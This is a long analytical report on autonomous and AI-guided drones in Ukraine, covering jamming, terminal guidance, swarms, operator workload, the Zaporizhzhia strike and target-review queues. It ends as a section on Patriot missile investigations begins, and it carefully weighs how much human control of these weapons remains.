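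Satellite control also gives a private company a say in where the operator has a link. In August 2026, Ukraine wanted to use Starlink-equipped drones against missile launchers up to 200 kilometres inside Russia but needed Elon Musk's approval, according to the Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk’s go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026).

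## Field evidence from Ukraine: jamming and attacks completed without a link

Drone pilots near the front in Ukraine often lose the link to their drones completely. Jamming has caused large numbers of drones on both sides to crash before reaching their targets, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a news report from the front. Both armies now use software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. Both also fly drones controlled through cables, which jamming cannot affect.

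### How jamming cuts off the pilot

A radio-controlled drone receives commands on one signal and sends video back on another. A jammer can drown out either signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so a pilot may still see the target but be unable to steer.

The link is most vulnerable at the end of the flight. By then the drone is far from its pilot, so the pilot's signal is weak, and the drone is close to something the enemy wants to protect. It is also flying lower, where hills and buildings can block the signal.

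Pilots can lose the link even without jamming. The Hornet's Starlink signal can drop out during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, whose interview with Business Insider is reported in 24 Kanal's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). If a drone dives to attack, its operator may therefore lose control just as the strike begins.

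After lock-on, terminal guidance software tracks the target from one camera image to the next and corrects the drone's course by itself, without restoring the link.

### An attack that continues after the link fails

Suppose a drone pilot searching a road finds a truck, judges that it is military and locks the drone onto it from 600 metres away. At 30 metres a second, the drone will arrive in 20 seconds. The pilot no longer has to steer but can still call off the attack. Five seconds after lock-on, the link fails, and the software flies the drone into the truck.

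By the time the software locks on, the pilot has decided that the truck is a lawful target, that it is worth a drone, and that nothing nearby rules out the strike. In the last 15 seconds, the pilot cannot revise any of these decisions. A bus could pull up, or the soldiers in the truck could get out and surrender. The software could also lose the truck behind smoke and start following another vehicle, and nobody could correct it. People in the industry say the software often still needs improvement.

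Without terminal guidance, the pilot would lose control for the same 15 seconds, and the drone would come down wherever its last course took it, still carrying its explosive. The guidance software therefore makes a jammed drone more likely to hit the target a person chose. It also makes losing the abort command more serious, because an unguided drone would probably have missed both the truck and the bus.

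Jamming can also affect the pilot's decision before the link fails. A pilot who expects to lose the signal has a reason to lock on early, when the target is still small on the screen. A truck looks more than three times as long from 600 metres as from two kilometres. Locking on from farther away protects more of the attack from jamming, but the pilot chooses the target with a worse view of it and has to accept a longer flight without control.

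If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, there is nothing to lock on to. An army that wants to attack where this happens has to keep the pilot connected some other way or let the software find the target.

### How common terminal guidance is

In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks. 24 Kanal reported that drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and struck their assigned targets automatically. But neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to a report by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

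That changed quickly. According to the website Trench Art, AI targeting first came into large-scale use on short-range FPV drones in 2025, and on the winged drones that Ukraine calls "middle strike" weapons in 2026. The news report on jamming says that Ukraine has introduced dozens of these guidance systems and installed some in thousands of drones. By August 2026, a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones had the lock-on function, according to Zhluktenko.

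"Thousands" of drones is a small share of Ukraine's production. A Pentagon official quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026) said Ukraine will make 6 to 7 million small FPV attack drones in 2026. Even 100,000 drones with terminal guidance would be less than 2% of that. When he was defence minister, Fedorov told Resilience Media that the ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones, which implies that many still lacked them.

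The Hornet is the clearest case of wide use. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, or over 100 a day. The drone has a range of more than 200 kilometres, and Rozouvan describes its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

It is less clear how much of the targeting the Hornet's software does. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI on its middle-strike drones can identify targets in the final phase of flight (*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Euromaidan Press, 2026). "Identify" could mean recognising a truck the operator has already chosen, or finding one without help. Zhluktenko says the operator makes the final choice of target. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by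 AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that the software's exact role was very difficult to establish, and that the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment on it.

All these figures count drones or guidance systems, not attacks completed without a link. A pilot may use lock-on and still watch the video until impact, with time to abort. The number of strikes in which the pilot could no longer abort could be much lower than the number of drones with the software.

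### Whether it improves hit rates

The evidence that terminal guidance helps drones hit their targets is mostly anecdotal. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex recalled hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it," he said in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. His account is plausible, since jamming causes thousands of drones to crash early, but one strike isn't enough to estimate a hit rate.

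The Hornet campaign provides larger numbers, though they have the same weakness. President Zelensky said Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April 2026. That count would rise if Ukraine simply launched more drones. In NV's *Hornet vs Zebra* (2026), a Hornet operator called Chicago warned against crediting the improvement to one drone. His unit had also refined its tactics, gained experience, worked more closely with intelligence units and sped up its decisions.

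Most of this information comes from people who buy, fly or sell the drones. The defence ministry has a policy to defend, manufacturers have a product to sell, and soldiers have an incentive to report hits. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes a Ukrainian scheme that gives units points they can exchange for more equipment when they have verified hits on Russian targets. A pilot who loses the video before impact may have trouble proving a hit.

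A fair test would compare guided and unguided drones flown by similar crews against similar targets under similar jamming, and count every launch. Even then, a high hit rate would show only that the drones reached the objects they locked on to. If a pilot mistook a farm vehicle for a military truck, better guidance would make the mistake more likely to kill someone.

### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries commands one way and video the other, so there is no radio signal to jam. It also lets the pilot control the drone where terrain would block radio, as TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber Optic Drone War* explains. As long as the cable holds, the pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away in the last few seconds if they react in time.

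Ukraine's National Guard has switched to these drones very quickly. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that they made up 70% of the drones the Guard uses, up from about 20%. Most of the Guard's drones therefore counter jamming with a connection that keeps the pilot in control.

The National Guard is probably not typical of Ukraine's forces as a whole. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) cites defence ministry figures of 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. The second figure works out at 86,000 or more a month, equal to roughly one-sixth of the estimated output of about 500,000 FPV drones a month.

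The real share may be higher because the ministry's contracts don't cover everything units receive. Ihor Raikov, who heads the drone service of the National Guard's Khartiia unit, told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand for fibre-optic drones. Volunteers supply some of these drones, and units can get more with their points.

Russia uses the same technology. The manufacturer of one Russian model claims that the country makes up to 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, though this claim also serves as advertising for its product. In UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped*, a platoon commander in a Ukrainian drone battalion in the Kharkiv area said that 20% to 30% of the Russian drones there were fibre-optic.

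The cable's length limits how far the drone can fly, though that limit has risen. *Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз* (2026), a report by the Russian military television channel Zvezda, quotes a Russian soldier who winds the spools as saying that 10 kilometres was a serious achievement when he started and that crews now talk of 50. Cables can also snag or break. The price of key components rose sharply, and Ukraine's defence ministry has had to adjust its contracts as a result.

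A cable preserves the pilot's control but doesn't reduce the pilot's workload. Someone still has to fly each drone by hand, so the fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can manage at once, stays at about one. Terminal guidance takes over some of the flying, which gives an army short of pilots a reason to want it even where jamming is weak.

Armies can use both approaches. RBC-Ukraine's *Нацгвардія отримає дві моделі дронів з навігацією на основі ШІ* (2026) reports that the National Guard will also receive two AI-navigated drone models, the Linza and the Zoom. Russia has tried both approaches on the Molniya, a cheap attack drone. The Institute for the Study of War noted footage from September 2025 of the Molniya-2 striking targets while guided through a fibre-optic cable, and by the following summer Russia was flying Molniyas with no connection to a pilot.

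### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya drone in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. The report relied on Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry. It said conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of these drones.

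Three days later, about six Molniyas flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The most detailed account is Andrew Kramer's New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Kramer writes that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software chose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. This conclusion comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

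*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Nobody approved the final aim point or could stop the drone, but a person had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, which headlines calling the drone fully autonomous left out. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS made the narrower claim that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

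Much had changed since Bondar's earlier interview for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. She said then that full autonomy was far from deployment and that only separate functions, such as navigation and target recognition, were in use at the front.

### What the wreckage can establish

Investigators found cameras on the Molniyas but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Together, these findings are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. They don't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link. A drone controlled through a cable doesn't need one either, but investigators would probably have found its spool in the wreckage.

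The drones also carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified it from the newspaper's photographs and said it does not sell the computer in Russia, although resellers offer it widely. Bondar considers it the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the same computer can help a drone navigate, and finding one doesn't show what software it was running. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile.

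Ukrainian officials say that the data on the drone's computer was unencrypted and included images of the terrain, which the drone could match with its camera's view to stay on course. They also say that the code showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the ability to recognise targets distinguishes this drone from one that flies to a map reference and explodes.

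The public evidence has two gaps. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two AI-equipped Molniyas that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The interpretation of the code comes from one side in the war, and Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

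Even so, the evidence that Russia was testing drones that choose their own aim points is fairly strong. It includes recovered machines, hardware that the manufacturer identified, and similar wreckage from before 6 July. The evidence about what this drone was aiming at is weaker, because the drone hit a wall first.

The drone killed the three victims because it flew into a building on its way to a place that a person had chosen. As far as anyone has reported, the software did not select them, so their deaths are also a poor example of a machine choosing to kill someone. A pilot with live video might have noticed people near the station and turned away, or might have steered around the building and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people.

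Local air defence officials say that Russia has repeatedly targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres, in its tests in the city. A person chose those destinations, and putting a pilot back in control would not necessarily have protected civilians. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026), a Ukrainian air force spokesman says that Russian operators have deliberately steered Shaheds at cars and mobile air defence crews.

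### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

In July 2026, shortly after he was dismissed as defence minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine had used a similar weapon in test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said the drone chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. It was not yet in mass production.

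Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, and he had little reason to invent something that contradicts Ukraine's stated policy that a human must decide whether to strike. But he was also enthusiastic about robotic warfare and said he might join a company working on this weapon. His account doesn't include what the drones attacked, how often they chose correctly, or whether a person had limited them to a certain area or type of target.

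Meduza says that no deaths from these attacks have been reported. Gizmodo restates this as tests "with no civilian casualties", which a lack of reported deaths doesn't establish. Without a link, there may be no video or operator's log of what happened, a problem Small Wars Journal raises about autonomous weapons in general. Details of the Zaporizhzhia tests became public because some of the drones failed to explode and the other side recovered them. If that happened in Crimea, Russia would have the wreckage.

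Kramer's article on Zaporizhzhia cites experts who make a serious argument for this kind of software. They think weapons should one day be required to have AI, because an unguided bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit. A drone could, in principle, avoid an ambulance if its software recognised the ambulance and someone had programmed it to hold back, but the reported contents of the Molniya's code concern what to attack.

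### Who chose the place and who chose the target

The table separates these attacks by whether a person or the software chose the place and the target.

| Place | Target | Reported examples | Main reason software took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | person | FPV drones with lock-on; Hornets, by Zhluktenko's account | jamming, or a signal lost for other reasons |
| person | software | Zaporizhzhia; the claimed test near Chasiv Yar | deliberate choice |
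| software | software | none confirmed | would have to be deliberate choice |

When a pilot picks the target and the software only finishes the attack, jamming usually ends the pilot's control. The pilot's workload has little to do with it, since even a pilot with one drone and no other tasks can't send a command through a jammed link. The army has installed the guidance software to prepare for jamming, but the pilot keeps watching if the link holds.

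The Zaporizhzhia drones had no link to jam. Their designers deliberately left it out, probably partly because of jamming. Radio silence also makes a drone harder to detect, and drone pilots have become prime targets, so an army has several reasons to do without them. No operator was assigned to supervise the final approach, so overload doesn't explain why no one could intervene.

The claimed test near Chasiv Yar belongs in the same row. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area, so someone had at least chosen the area. How much control that gave them depends on what else was there. If the area held only enemy trenches, choosing it would be nearly the same as choosing the target, but giving the drones the same instruction in a village would leave the most important decision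 to the software.

The drones in Crimea chose their own targets, but Fedorov's account doesn't establish who chose the area. Someone probably did, because a drone has a limited range and whoever launches it normally has some idea of where it will go. A weapon that chose both the area and its targets would need permission to search a very large area for many kinds of target.

Some weapons fit more than one row. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone used by the Khartiia brigade, which can recognise a target from a database, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. Identifying the drone used in an attack therefore doesn't establish whether a pilot chose the target.

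These cases relate to workload only indirectly, since none shows an overloaded operator losing control of a weapon. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says that autonomous functions help drones resist jamming and also let one operator control more of them at once. His argument is consistent with the fan-out models, though his company benefits from it. An army that installs software to get a single drone through jamming can later use it as a reason to give each pilot several drones.

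## Field evidence from Ukraine: operator ratios, swarms and target queues

Most drones in Ukraine still have a pilot each, although much of the debate about human control assumes one person in charge of many. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake treats even one operator per drone as an unusually small crew. Other uncrewed systems typically need several operators each, and he says some older drones need as many as 150 to 200 people, including maintenance and targeting crews.

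Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, points out that each operator depends on drivers, engineers, people who assemble the bombs, and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. The operator ratio, the number of weapons assigned to one person, can therefore rise a good deal while the number of people needed per weapon falls much less.

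### Spider's Web and its pilots

In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks. Although the attack looked like a swarm from the outside, President Zelensky said that evening, in *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), that Ukraine had used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved".

Vasyl Maliuk, then head of Ukraine's security service, told journalists three weeks later that the pilots had come to the control point at five in the morning. Each received one particular aircraft as a target, along with a model of the terrain and a route, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025). In *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the Security Service of Ukraine says it had gathered the best operators from its special operations centre.

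The pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, according to Kateryna Bondar in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. An autopilot kept each drone stable between commands, which made a slow connection easier to cope with. Bondar thinks software probably helped the pilots aim at weak points on the aircraft, but she found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own. Some drones reportedly lost their signal and finished the attack automatically. If so, their pilots couldn't have aborted at the end, though the drones would still have been attacking aircraft that a person had chosen.

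If the Ukrainian government's account is accurate, people can still select the targets in an attack with more than a hundred drones. But the conditions were very favourable. Ukraine had 18 months to prepare, plenty of skilled pilots for one morning, and large targets parked in known places. A pilot with one drone and one parked bomber has a light workload by the standards of this war.

### The pressure to give each pilot more drones

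Ukraine can't staff every attack that way. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some as few as 30%. When Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men were evading mobilisation. Russian attacks on drone crews make the shortage worse. Drake says that training one operator of a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, which becomes hard to manage when an army needs operators for thousands of drones.

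Drake also expects one-to-many control to save lives, because a small team can work from a protected position with fewer people and fewer radio signals near the front. One operator could send out a group in which one drone finds a target, another confirms it and a third strikes, a job that once took several teams. In his account, the operator no longer flies the drones but still authorises engagements. Whether the operator has time to do that properly depends on how many requests arrive together.

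Ukrainian units have begun to assign more drones to each operator. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that a unit called Lasar's Group is assigning a whole raid to a single operator to save manpower. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) describes a similar system for cargo drones in *Multi-drone control*. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly themselves most of the way. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system, though the ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator controlled.

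The staggered take-off matters for human control because it spaces out the times when the drones need a pilot. Suppose five drones each need three minutes of manual flying at the end. If they arrive three minutes apart, one pilot can fly them all by hand. If they all arrive at once, the fifth has to wait 12 minutes or be flown by software. A cargo drone can often wait, but a commander sending bombers has a reason to want them over the target together, since drones that arrive one by one give the defenders time to react. Arriving together is therefore the most useful tactic militarily, but it leaves the pilot with the least attention for each drone.

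### Swarmer's software in combat

Drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves without waiting for a pilot to switch between them. The best-known Ukrainian examples use software from Swarmer. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, that his unit had used the software more than 100 times. The unit typically flew three drones, and the officer said other units had used as many as eight.

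In a common mission, a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers attack a Russian trench. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then determine which of them will release its bombs and when. Swarmer says a human ultimately decides whether to fire.

That claim depends on when the operator gives the command to engage. If the operator gives it after seeing the trench on video, the operator has chosen the target and the drones only arrange the attack. If the operator gives it before the search begins, the software determines what counts as an enemy position. The officer's description fits either sequence. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarizes the newspaper's report and adds some details, supports the first reading. In that account, the operator orders strikes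 on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission.

According to the same summary, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, which would weaken the operator's power to abort. An abort order would wait half a minute on average and a full minute at worst, far longer than the delay on any satellite link. The wait may seldom matter when the target is a trench on the front line, but it would matter a great deal in a town.

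The software saves labour. The officer said these missions need three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. Using the same crew for eight drones would mean fewer people per drone, but the officer's figures don't cover that case.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, has since said a person can step in if something goes wrong with a single drone, but that intervening in a swarm becomes impossible. This is hard to reconcile with an operator being able to abort. Kupriienko may have meant larger groups, since an operator could plausibly follow two bombers but not ten FPV drones attacking at once.

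Kupriienko compares his approach to a "kill box", a military term for an area where forces may attack certain targets. A commander might send ten drones to find and strike any tanks or electronic-warfare equipment in a marked area. Whoever assigns the task is responsible for making sure no civilians are there, just as with rocket artillery. A person chooses the area and the kinds of target, and the software finds the individual targets.

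The comparison with artillery is reasonable up to a point. Drones that can recognise a tank should do less damage to everything around it than a salvo of rockets. But rockets land soon after the order, whereas drones may search for much longer, and a family could drive into the area in the meantime. If nobody can intervene, the commander's check for civilians has to stay correct until the last drone has struck.

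### Disagreement over what counts as a swarm

Tollast writes that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine’s battlefields". He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what current technology can do. In July 2026, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, said that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet", according to Rozouvan in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*. This seems to directly contradict an officer who says his unit has used such software more than 100 times.

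Much of the disagreement comes from how people define a swarm. Pavlenko uses the word for software that lets many drones strike a target together without an operator. Swarmer's trench attacks involve an operator, so they don't count under that definition. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), sees elements of real swarm behaviour in Swarmer's system, but says that coordinating three, eight or even 25 drones is still far from operating hundreds. If a swarm is any group of drones that coordinate among themselves, Ukraine has used small swarms in combat.

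Kryzhanivska cites a much larger figure, a report of more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024. But many of those missions may have used the software for something simpler than a swarm attack, since Kupriienko also said that cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread.

Drones running Swarmer's software at one point exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, the officer told the Wall Street Journal. The software also makes each drone more expensive, a serious drawback for an army that loses so many.

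Russian forces launch hundreds of Shahed-type drones at a time, but Pavlenko says the drones don't reach the target area simultaneously after flying 200 kilometres. He also says Russia struggles to attack one distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once. Veselov explains that individual Shaheds generally follow assigned routes, with no public evidence that hundreds of them divide up targets in flight. Such a raid may involve very few people per drone without overloading any of them, because people make most of the decisions before launch. Operator ratio is therefore a useful guide to workload only when the drones need human input during flight.

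### Forecasts of hundreds of drones per operator

The highest numbers of drones per operator come from tests, designs and predictions. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's national security committee, predicted that one operator might control hundreds of patrol drones as early as 2026, according to dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*. The drones would watch the ground between the two armies and return to base stations to recharge. Kostenko said a person would remain in the decision-making loop and that nobody was considering full autonomy.

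| Drones | Who gives the figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with up to 8 in other hands | Ukrainian officer, in To Vima | reported combat use |
| 5 | Mukhina | bomber raids by Lasar's Group |
| 25 | Swarmer's chief executive, in To Vima | a test |
| 100 | RUSI | what one person can reliably control today, in Tollast's view |
| hundreds | Kostenko, in dev.ua | a forecast for 2026 |
| up to 690 | Swarmer's chief executive, in Kryzhanivska | the software's stated capacity |

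Tollast contrasts the figure of 100 with a 2007 study that predicted a limit of five vehicles even with perfect autonomy. The commanders at Fort Campbell did supervise roughly 100 robots, but they didn't have to identify targets. In November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was still working to expand group control, and the example it gave of such control was cargo delivery.

Keeping a person in the loop would be demanding at the scale Kostenko describes. If each of 300 patrol drones reported one possible target an hour, the operator would receive a report every 12 seconds on average.

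### Three rules for a group's decision

Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), argues that accountability for a swarm depends on the rule that turns the drones' separate readings into one action. Engineers and commanders choose this rule before the swarm flies. If it doesn't require a human decision at a given point, a commander can't find one there afterwards. Oktenli describes three rules and relates each to the war in Ukraine, but these links are his own interpretation, and he doesn't cite any drone's actual software.

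Under the first rule, a small group attacks a target only when it meets every member's threshold. Oktenli sees this rule in Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, when people confirmed targets explicitly and responsibility was easy to trace. But the rule preserves human control only if people give the confirmations. The wrong target could meet the thresholds of three drones running the same software without any person having looked at it.

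Under the second rule, an attack succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and the loss of the rest is accepted. Oktenli thinks Ukraine is moving in this direction and worries that responsibility spreads across the whole group, so no single drone's behaviour can establish whether the operation was lawful. Spider's Web fits this rule fairly well, with 117 drones for the 41 aircraft that Ukraine says it hit. Yet a pilot had a specific target for each drone. Whether a human still makes the decision depends on who chooses each drone's target, not on how many drones the attacker expects to lose.

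Under the third rule, one drone leads and the others follow. The human decision is easy to locate because it lies in the instructions someone gave the leader. However, an enemy who misleads the leader misleads every follower. Oktenli gives Russia's long-range strike packages as an example, but if most Shaheds only follow assigned routes, as Veselov says, there may be no leader in flight to mislead.

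The first and third rules would also produce different mistakes. Suppose each of three drones has a 10% chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one. If the leader decides alone, the group attacks the lorry 10% of the time. If all three must agree and their errors are independent, it attacks 0.1% of the time. But the group would also miss more real targets if all three had to agree. If each drone recognises a military lorry 90% of the time, all three will do so only 73% of the time. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the drones would run the same software and see the lorry from similar angles, so the group would attack a civilian lorry more than 0.1% of the time.

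The operator's workload also differs. Confirming every drone's reading takes 100 decisions for 100 drones, while instructing a leader takes one decision however many drones follow. The rule that requires the least work from an overloaded operator therefore puts the human decision furthest from the individual strike.

### The Avengers target queue

An operator can also be overloaded without controlling any drones. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, analyses video from drones and other cameras and identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It works within Delta, a command system that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. Avengers doesn't fire weapons; according to The Cipher Brief, people validate the targets, allocate scarce munitions and manage escalation.

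At its maximum rate, Avengers produces one detection every 50 seconds around the clock. Ten hypothetical reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift every day, would have about 170 seconds per detection. They would be busy about 36% of the time if each check took one minute, and 71% if it took two, which is slightly above the level at which performance deteriorated in several earlier studies. The actual number of reviewers and the time they spend on each detection are not public.

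Detections would also arrive unevenly. If half of a week's detections came during two days of heavy fighting, the same ten reviewers would have 96 seconds for each detection on those days.

However, not every detection leads to a strike, because several cameras may detect the same truck and Ukraine won't have the munitions to attack everything it finds. If only one detection in ten became a candidate for a strike, the ten reviewers would have 28 minutes for each candidate. A person could then make a careful decision about every strike, even if nobody looked closely at most of the detections.

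Avengers may also reduce analysts' workload. Without it, they would have to search the video themselves, and much of it presumably contains nothing of interest. Ukrainian officials say the system is meant to filter information, not to replace human judgement. An analyst who no longer spends the shift looking for trucks has more time to decide whether a particular truck is a lawful target. That benefit shrinks if commanders expect a faster decision in return. According to the article, AI and cheap drones have already cut the time from detection to attack from days to minutes.

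### Interceptors that need no approval

The Octopus interceptor drone doesn't need a person to approve each interception. The argument for this is that waiting for approval during a mass raid could get people killed. The Cipher Brief compares Octopus to the American category of "operator-supervised" weapons, which select and engage targets while a person watches and can intervene.

Zelensky said that nearly 500 Russian drones attacked the night before Spider's Web. If 500 drones came within range in a single hour, one would arrive about every seven seconds. One person taking ten seconds per approval would need 83 minutes to approve all the interceptions. Two people could keep up on average, but not if many drones arrived in the same minute.

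Piloting the interceptors by hand would take far more people. If each interception took a pilot ten minutes, stopping 500 drones in an hour would require at least 84 pilots. Most of the labour saving would therefore come from automating the flight. An army could let software fly the interceptors and still have a few people approve their targets, as long as those people had enough time and information.

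That would be easiest for interceptors that fly for several minutes. In the interception controlled from a basement in Kyiv, the pilot armed the drone two minutes into its flight. The case for removing approval is stronger when a weapon has only seconds to protect a building, or when a late approval is likely to kill someone and a wrong interception isn't. If 2% of the approvals in this example came too late, ten attack drones would get through, whereas hitting a Russian decoy would waste only an interceptor. Hitting a crewed aircraft would be much worse, so the limits commanders set beforehand on where and what an interceptor may attack matter a great deal.

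The Cipher Brief's article describes how Octopus is supposed to work, but doesn't report how often it has intercepted anything without approval.

### Erosion inferred from volume and tempo

The same article makes the most direct claim that workload is eroding human control in Ukraine, describing the war as "empirical evidence" that the loss of human oversight is "a systemic reality of modern combat". As evidence, it cites the number of targets, the speed of the attacks and the shortage of people. It doesn't report how long reviews took, how often people overruled the software, or how many wrong recommendations they approved. It says that analysts in other conflicts, including Gaza, have already been seen approving targets without proper checks, but it gives no figures for those conflicts either.

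The inference is reasonable, because no one can study an unlimited number of targets in a fixed time. But volume alone doesn't show that reviewers have reached their limit. An army whose detections doubled could also double its reviewers, remove duplicates or ignore the less important targets.

Units that use group control and swarms have published figures on output and staffing. The cargo battalion counted deliveries, and the officer who uses Swarmer's software counted missions and crew members. These figures are evidence that the technology saves labour, but they don't measure whether human control erodes. Measuring that would require comparing the same operators' decisions in quiet and busy periods, including the time they spent on each target and the mistakes they caught. Ukraine may well hold some of this information, but it would have an obvious military reason to keep it secret.

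## Accident and strike investigations

Most detailed accounts of how people supervised automated weapons involve crewed missile systems and targeting software, not small drones. Missile crews work close to their launchers, so they don't usually have to deal with a jammed or slow link to the weapon. But like some drone operators, they have to accept or reject a machine's judgement about a target, and investigators or reporters have reconstructed how some crews decided. Nobody could reconstruct such a decision for the final approach of the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because no operator was supervising it.

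### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and missiles in flight. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that Patriot operates in lower, much more crowded airspace, where objects are more likely to be misidentified. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because crews had too little time to handle each step against a ballistic missile themselves.

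During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had few enemy targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Almost everything on the radar was friendly, but the software and training were suited to heavy missile attack. A general in charge of Army air defence training described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews therefore had to cope with a sudden demand after a long quiet spell rather than a constant stream of targets.

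### The British Tornado

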